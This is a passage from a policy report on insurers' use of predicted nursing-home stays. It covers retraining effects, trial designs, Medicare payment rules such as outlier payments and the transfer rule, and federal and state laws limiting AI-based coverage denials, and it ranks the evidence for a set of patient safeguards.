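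Retraining may also work better than the basic convergence theorem suggests. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) proves that if some part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, retraining converges to the direction of that part, however small it is compared with the model's influence. The method must include a suitable form of regularization, which limits how large the model's weights can grow. If confusion adds three times as many days as living alone, the model would learn that ratio, but not necessarily the number of days. If every patient has to leave on the predicted day, no part of the outcome is independent of the model, so the result doesn't apply.

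Drift-resistant training is meant to undo the model's influence on its inputs. In *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks*, Makowski, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2025) train one network to find features that stay the same when the data change, and another to turn changed data back into something like the original. The system learns from only two datasets, one from before the change and one from just after it, so it assumes that later changes will go in the same direction.

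The researchers tested the method on credit records with artificial changes added. Over ten rounds, the new classifier's accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, while an ordinary model that was never retrained fell from 72% to 63%. When the ordinary model used the restored data, its accuracy fell less, from 73% to 68%. A model retrained with correct labels every round stayed at about 71%. The researchers knew of no public dataset with real, known changes of this kind. The method also addresses the wrong problem for nursing homes, because restoring a patient's original characteristics wouldn't show how many more days she needed after her coverage ended.

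Even if these methods worked perfectly, they would only achieve the goal somebody chose for them. In the earlier example, payment ceilings of 10 days and zero days are both performatively optimal because neither has any error, even though nobody gets any care when the ceiling is zero.

Adding patients' outcomes to the goal helps, but someone still has to decide how much they count. *Learning through Capacity Awareness to Minimize Hospital Readmissions* (2026) derives an optimal discharge policy for a simplified hospital and shows that it sends fewer patients home when the penalty for readmission is larger. In the copayment study, an extra day in a nursing home raised Medicare's total spending over 90 days by $396 and cut readmissions by 1.1 percentage points, or about $36,000 for each readmission avoided. The optimal recommendation would therefore be to leave a day sooner if avoiding a readmission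 is valued at $20,000, but to stay if it is valued at $50,000.

### Testing the deployment on patients

A cluster randomized trial can show whether using a model helps patients, whatever method its developer chose. The nursing homes or wards assigned to use the model should also adopt the staff goals and payment rules that come with it, and the trial's main outcome should be something like readmission or the ability to walk.

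Such a trial is feasible for common harms. About 14% of nursing home patients return to hospital within 30 days. If using a model shortened stays by a day and raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points, a trial would need about 8,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Randomizing whole nursing homes could easily double that number, because patients in the same home tend to have similar outcomes.

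Updating a model makes its effects harder to test, since patients who arrive later may be scored by a different version. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a way to evaluate a changing model without randomization when patients who score above a cutoff receive treatment. The method calculates the scores that patients would have received from other versions of the model and compares patients whose scores would have been similar.

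An organization can continue the test after launch by keeping a random holdout group, whose members differ from other patients only in having no prediction. If it held out 10,000 of 100,000 patients, it could almost certainly detect a 1.5-point rise in readmissions among the rest.

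## Which rules on the use of a prediction protect the people it concerns?

To stop the harm a prediction causes, somebody has to change the payment, rule or goal that makes people follow the prediction, because measuring the harm isn't enough. Medicare has made such changes to its hospital prices for decades, and since 2024 federal and state rules have also limited how insurers use algorithms.

### Repairs to the fixed price

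A hospital paid a fixed price has a reason to refuse patients who will obviously cost far more. Economists call such refusals patient dumping, and *Patient dumping, outlier payments, and optimal healthcare payment policy under asymmetric information* points out that they can cause fatal delays in treatment. Outlier payments are the usual remedy. In fiscal year 2026, the hospital bears the first $40,397 of costs above its normal payment and Medicare pays 80% of the rest, according to *Hospital Acute Inpatient Services Payment System* (2024), a guide from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

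Suppose the pneumonia patient's care costs $100,000 and the normal payment is $12,000. The outlier payment is about $38,000, so the hospital loses $50,000 instead of $88,000. But if she stays 14 days and her care costs $15,600, the hospital receives nothing beyond the normal payment. If her care costs $3,000 plus $900 a day, she would have to stay 55 days before outlier payments began. Outlier payments may help very expensive patients get into a hospital, but they do little for someone who needs a few extra days to recover.

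The evidence that these rules work is mostly theoretical. Medicare's DRG payment system included outlier payments from the start, but Newhouse and Byrne still found signs that patients with the longest stays had moved to exempt hospitals. Some countries also exclude the most variable care from DRG payment. *How Denmark, England, Estonia, France, Germany, and the USA Pay* found that these exclusions often cover cancer care and specialized pediatrics.

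Medicare's transfer rule addresses a more common problem, in which a hospital moves a patient to a nursing home early and keeps the full payment. The rule applies when a stay is at least one day shorter than the geometric mean length of stay for the DRG and the patient goes to another hospital or, in certain DRGs, to post-acute care. Medicare divides the full payment by that mean to get a daily rate. It generally pays twice the daily rate for the first day and the daily rate for each later day, up to the full payment.

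For the pneumonia patient, the geometric mean is 9.7 days, so the daily rate is $12,000 / 9.7, or $1,237. If she moves to a nursing home after 7 days, the hospital receives eight times that, or $9,897. Her care has cost $9,300, so the hospital gains $597 instead of $2,700.

| Days before the move | Hospital's cost | Gain at the full price | Payment under the transfer rule | Gain under the transfer rule |
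|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $5,700 | $6,300 | $4,948 | –$752 |
| 5 | $7,500 | $4,500 | $7,423 | –$77 |
| 7 | $9,300 | $2,700 | $9,897 | $597 |
| 8 | $10,200 | $1,800 | $11,134 | $934 |
| 9 | $11,100 | $900 | $12,000 | $900 |
| 10 | $12,000 | $0 | $12,000 | $0 |

If the hospital is paid the full price, it gains most by moving the patient as early as it can. Under the transfer rule, it loses money if it moves her in the first five days and does best if it moves her on day 8. Long-term care hospitals shifted their discharges when Medicare moved a payment threshold, which is good indirect evidence that hospitals respond to such incentives.

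The rule removes most of the reward for moving a patient to a nursing home early, but none of the reward for discharging her early without any follow-up care. Home health care counts only if it begins within three days of discharge. If the hospital sends the woman home on day 7 and no nurse visits that week, the hospital still receives the full $12,000.

Paying hospitals partly a fixed price and partly their actual costs would reduce the reward for every early discharge. The economists Randall Ellis and Thomas McGuire proposed this mixed payment in 1986, arguing that a fixed price alone leads to too little care if physicians give too much weight to the hospital's profit. With half of each, the hospital would lose $1,800 on the 14-day patient instead of $3,600, and each extra day would cost it $450 instead of $900. It would also keep only half of anything it saved, so it would have less reason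 to find cheaper ways to treat pneumonia.

Medicare has paid some small rural hospitals a blended rate, with 25% based on the standard rate and 75% on the hospital's own past costs. Because the blend uses past costs, an extra day for a current patient doesn't raise the payment, so it protects the hospital's budget more than it protects a slow-healing patient.

Hospitals can also respond to fixed prices by recording patients as sicker than their charts support, and coding audits address this. In the 1980s audit, most errors favored the hospital, which is good evidence that a second coder can detect the practice. It continued despite detection. Dafny found that hospitals recorded more complications after 1988 where doing so paid more.

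Providers can use AI to choose billing codes that pay more, and insurers can use it to lower the codes, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) from KFF, a health policy research organization. Since July 2026, Indiana has required a professional's review before an insurer lowers a code based on AI, and an Illinois law will require human review from 2028, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026), a guide for health plans.

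Patients also have a right to appeal a discharge. If someone in a Medicare Advantage plan appeals a hospital discharge, the plan has to show an outside reviewer that the discharge is correct. Placing the burden of proof on the plan matters because someone ill enough to need more days in hospital is in a poor position to assemble a case.

### Medicare's rule on predicted stays

In April 2023 CMS issued a rule that has applied to Medicare Advantage coverage since January 2024. Plans must base each decision about whether care is necessary on the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. They can use an algorithm to help, but not one that bases the decision on a larger dataset instead of the patient's circumstances.

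CMS's *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024) applies the rule to nursing homes. A plan may not end coverage because of a predicted length of stay alone. It may stop paying only if the patient no longer needs that level of care, and it must reassess her before sending notice that coverage is ending.

The ban on using a prediction "alone" is weak by itself. The medical director in Frances Walter's case cited her recovery as well as the predicted 16.6 days, so the director could have said the prediction was only one consideration. The requirement to reassess the patient is stronger because it concerns her condition on the day coverage ends. If she can't get to the bathroom without help, it doesn't matter how long similar patients stayed.

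CMS also told plans that they can't use AI to shift their coverage criteria over time. Retraining causes that kind of shift in the earlier ceiling example. But the ban would apply only if a regulator could show that the insurer used the prediction as a criterion, so an insurer that called the prediction a planning estimate could keep retraining the model.

Enforcement depends largely on CMS's audits. Meena Seshamani, then the director of Medicare, told KFF Health News in 2023 that the agency would consider fining plans that broke the rule or suspending enrollment in them. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy worried that the rule named no specific penalties. UnitedHealthcare said its practices were already "consistent" with the rule, which suggests it did not expect to change much. CMS later declined to add further limits on AI to its Medicare Advantage rule for 2026.

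### State laws

The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another qualified professional can make those decisions, after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The law also prohibits tools from relying solely on data about a group or harming patients "directly or indirectly". State regulators can inspect the tool and fine the health plan.

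That statute's most useful protection for a nursing home patient doesn't mention AI. A health plan that reviews care already under way cannot stop it until the patient's own provider has agreed to a care plan that suits the patient's needs. This gives someone who has examined the patient a say in what happens next.

Other parts of the law may protect patients less than they seem to. The California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025) says insurers must periodically review a tool's performance, use and outcomes. A review of accuracy alone would miss early discharges, so the regulator would also have to ask how patients did after they left.

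Four more states passed laws in 2025 against using AI to deny care as unnecessary, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Arizona's law requires a health care provider to review a request independently before the insurer refuses it. RISE counts seven more states with new laws on AI in coverage decisions in 2026. Most require a qualified person to make or review a denial. Among these states, Washington also makes insurers report what share of their denials AI aided, and Utah will also require reviewers to use independent medical judgment, according to National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026).

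| Rule | Main requirement | Who checks | Does it reach staff goals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rule, 2024 | Reassess the patient; don't end coverage on a prediction alone | CMS | Not directly |
| California SB 1120, 2025 | A qualified professional decides whether care is necessary | State health plan and insurance regulators | Not directly |
| Washington SB 5395, June 2026 | The same, plus reports on denials that AI aided | Insurance commissioner | Not directly |
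| Maryland HB 1563, June 2026 | Quarterly reports on denials | Insurance commissioner, who can investigate large increases | Not directly |
| Utah SB 319, January 2027 | Reviewers use independent medical judgment; insurers disclose their use of AI | Utah Insurance Department | Possibly, for reviewers who deny care |

These rules govern who may deny care and how. NaviHealth's reported goals applied to coordinators, who only chose which cases to refer to a physician. A qualified human still makes every denial, however many cases the coordinators refer. AJMC's *Insurers' AI Denials of Postacute Care Face Senate Scrutiny* reported that in 2024 Senate investigators recommended regulations to limit the influence of predictions on human reviewers. A rule against judging staff by their agreement with a prediction would be one way to do that.

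A California law that takes effect in January 2027 might come closer, though it applies to health care providers and not to insurers. AB 1979, described in Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care*, requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep their independent judgment when AI informs care. The law covers tools that help with decisions about the timing of care. Ranking hospital wards by how many patients leave on the predicted date could conflict with that requirement, but no court has yet had the chance to rule on this.

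State laws also leave many people unprotected. They generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage, so they would not have helped the nursing home patients whose stays NaviHealth predicted. KFF notes that federal law exempts employers' self-insured plans from most state insurance rules, and that these plans cover most workers with employer insurance. Where state laws do apply, large insurers can easily afford the fines, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *States try to rein in health insurers’ claim denials, with mixed results*.

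Some of these laws may not last. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override state AI laws that it considers cumbersome, and a December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge them in court. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order can't override state law by itself. Some states are going ahead with AI rules anyway. In September 2026 Connecticut announced rules for its state employees' health plans, and *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026) reports that the state comptroller wants similar rules for every plan the state regulates.

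### The insurers' case

Insurers object that limits on reviewing care will bring back the waste that reviews are meant to prevent. Tim Noel, who ran UnitedHealthcare's Medicare business, told CMS that its rule would "substantially limit MA plans' ability to actually manage care". Nursing homes paid by the day have little reason to discharge patients promptly, and an unnecessary week costs money and risks infection.

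The best evidence for this view comes from Roy, Hutchins and colleagues (2025), in *Postacute Care Use and Outcomes Among Medicare Advantage vs Traditional Medicare Beneficiaries*. They used the growth of Medicare Advantage between 2015 and 2021 to compare people who had probably joined because more plans became available with similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare. Joining a plan was associated with nursing home stays 6.3 days shorter, from a baseline of about 35 days. The readmission rate was 1.5 percentage points lower, mortality was about the same, and slightly more patients regained abilities such as dressing and bathing.

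The comparison is imperfect because the researchers had to adjust for a large change in who was in the Medicare Advantage group, where the share of Black patients fell from 34% in 2015 to 13% in 2021. The study also covers everything that plans do, including coordinating care and choosing which nursing homes to work with, and doesn't isolate plans that hold staff to predicted dates. Its averages could also hide harm to a few patients.

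Even so, it is strong evidence against an outright ban on insurers shortening stays. The copayment study, by contrast, found that a stay one day shorter raised readmissions by 1.5 percentage points. The copayment applies whether or not patients have recovered, whereas an insurer can at least try to identify those who are ready to leave. If that explains the difference, the benefit of managing stays depends on assessing each patient, which a fixed date discourages.

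### Safeguards inside an organization

The most direct safeguard is to stop paying or disciplining staff for matching predictions. Former NaviHealth employees said that fear of consequences changed the tool's role, and delivery riders described something similar. Managers still need some way to notice a coordinator who approves every extension, so they could have a second clinician check a random sample of each coordinator's decisions, approvals as well as referrals. This would check whether the coordinator was right, though it costs more than comparing two numbers in a spreadsheet.

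A new clinical assessment before coverage ends can also show what a prediction missed. Judith Sullivan, 76, was recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home in 2023 when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying. She could walk only a few feet, even with help. According to KFF Health News, neither the denial notice nor her nH Predict report included the facts that she couldn't climb stairs and that her wound needed a new dressing every day. Anyone who had watched her try to walk would have had more information than the report contained. She lost two appeals and a hearing before a judge.

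Assessments take clinicians' time, and insurers can reasonably say that examining every patient daily would be wasteful. But if the insurer schedules an assessment only on the predicted date, the prediction still determines who has to justify staying. Assessing everyone at regular intervals would avoid this and also find patients who are ready to leave before the predicted date.

Some organizations might try to make a limit fairer by counting deviations in both directions. An insurer could, for example, review every stay that ends more than five days before or after the prediction. Of the ten patients in the first example, all with a prediction of 17 days, it would review the one who stayed 11 days and the one who stayed 24. But if the insurer stops paying on day 17, the patient who would have stayed 24 days leaves that day and isn't reviewed. A two-sided limit can't detect patients whose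 stays were cut to match the prediction, because those stays don't deviate from it. Japanese hospitals, whose daily rates discourage both very short and very long stays, still plan around a single date.

Separating the people who make predictions from those who profit from them seems more promising, though the available evidence is mixed. A company that earns more from shorter stays has a reason to prefer low predictions. But HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that naviHealth refused 14% of nursing home admissions, compared with 11% for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Using a separate company therefore doesn't predict whether refusals will be more or less common. Insurers can also argue for making the predictions themselves, because whoever pays for a patient's next hospital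 stay has a reason not to discharge her too early, which an independent company paid only to reduce nursing home days would lack.

Public reporting lets outsiders compare insurers, but the figures have to cover the relevant decisions. LeadingAge (2026), an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people, says that figures for all services combined understate the problems patients have in getting post-acute care. In July 2026 two senators asked three large insurers how many notices they had issued to end nursing home coverage, how long patients had stayed by then, and how many had appealed and won. Outsiders could learn much more about predicted dates from those figures than from an overall denial rate.

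Reported figures can become targets too. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for more routine services that it always approves, and it can lower its reversal rate by making appeals harder to win. Insurers may also interpret Washington's category "aided by AI" differently. If software uses a prediction to schedule a review and a physician then refuses coverage without seeing the prediction, one insurer might count the denial as aided by AI and another might not.

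### When review and appeals protect few people

Most of the new laws rely on a human reviewer, and in 2025 many insurers pledged to have medical professionals review clinical denials. How much review helps depends on how the insurer judges the reviewers. Suppose 100 patients reach their predicted date and 20 of them still need skilled care. A reviewer who has to agree with the prediction 95% of the time can extend only five stays, so the other 15 patients lose coverage even though a qualified person reviewed their cases.

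Time pressure can have the same effect. AJMC reports that one UnitedHealthcare system cut the average review from ten minutes to six, though a nurse or doctor still had to look at the evidence. Six minutes isn't long to decide whether an 85-year-old can manage at home, though it may be plenty for an obvious approval.

The 15 patients can appeal, but most people don't. The inspector general found that patients and their providers appealed 18% of refused nursing home admissions and won 95% of those appeals. At these rates, two or three of the 15 would appeal and win. Review and appeals together would protect about eight of the 20 patients who needed more care. The rates could differ for people already in a nursing home, though the same obstacles apply to them.

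One obstacle to appealing is the bill for staying after coverage ends. Sullivan stayed 18 days after hers ended and owed $10,406.36. Ken Drost, 87, stayed an extra week after hip surgery and owed $2,624. His insurer had stopped paying after 16 days, exactly as many as naviHealth predicted, and it agreed to pay only when his third appeal was about to begin. People who can't risk a bill like that have to go home and appeal from there, so they miss days of care even if they win.

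Appeal rates for less serious decisions are far lower. State senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1120, cited 2021 data showing that insurers denied more than 49 million claims and patients appealed fewer than 0.2% of them, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance*. The similar figure in the UnitedHealth lawsuit probably comes from the same data. Many of the denied claims would have been for small bills, which few people bother to contest.

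A regulator could send a random sample of denials to outside physicians, including denials that nobody challenged. With 400 cases, it could estimate the share of wrong denials to within about five percentage points. That would be far more informative than the reversal rate, which covers only the people who appeal. The main objection is the cost of the physicians' time, but 400 reviews are few for a program that covers tens of millions of people.

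### Which safeguards have the best evidence?

| Rank | Safeguard | Best evidence for it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Payment that doesn't reward one discharge date | Discharges moved when Medicare moved a payment threshold | It shows a change in dates, not better health |
| 2 | Appeal to someone outside the insurer | Patients win many of the appeals they bring | Those who appeal may have unusually strong cases |
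| 3 | Coding audits | Second coders found errors that mostly favored hospitals | Hospitals continued to code for higher payment |
| 4 | No pay or discipline for matching predictions | Accounts from employees and delivery riders | No comparison of the same job with and without the goal |
| 5 | Fresh assessment before a cutoff | Managed stays were shorter without measurable harm on average, unlike stays that a copayment cut short | Plans differ from copayments in many other ways |
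| 6 | Public reporting of denials and reversals | It reveals large differences between insurers | The state laws are too new to show whether insurers change |
| 7 | Outlier and mixed payment | Economic theory | Little direct evidence about patients |
| 8 | Separating prediction from profit | Plausible incentives | Refusal rates don't follow a clear pattern |
| 9 | Limits in both directions | A general idea of fairness | Japanese hospitals still aim for a date |

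The order reflects how good the evidence is for each safeguard, not how much it would help. Ending staff goals might well protect more patients than coding audits do. An insurer could test this fairly cheaply by dropping the goal for a random half of its regional teams, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how long patients stayed and how many were back in hospital within a month.
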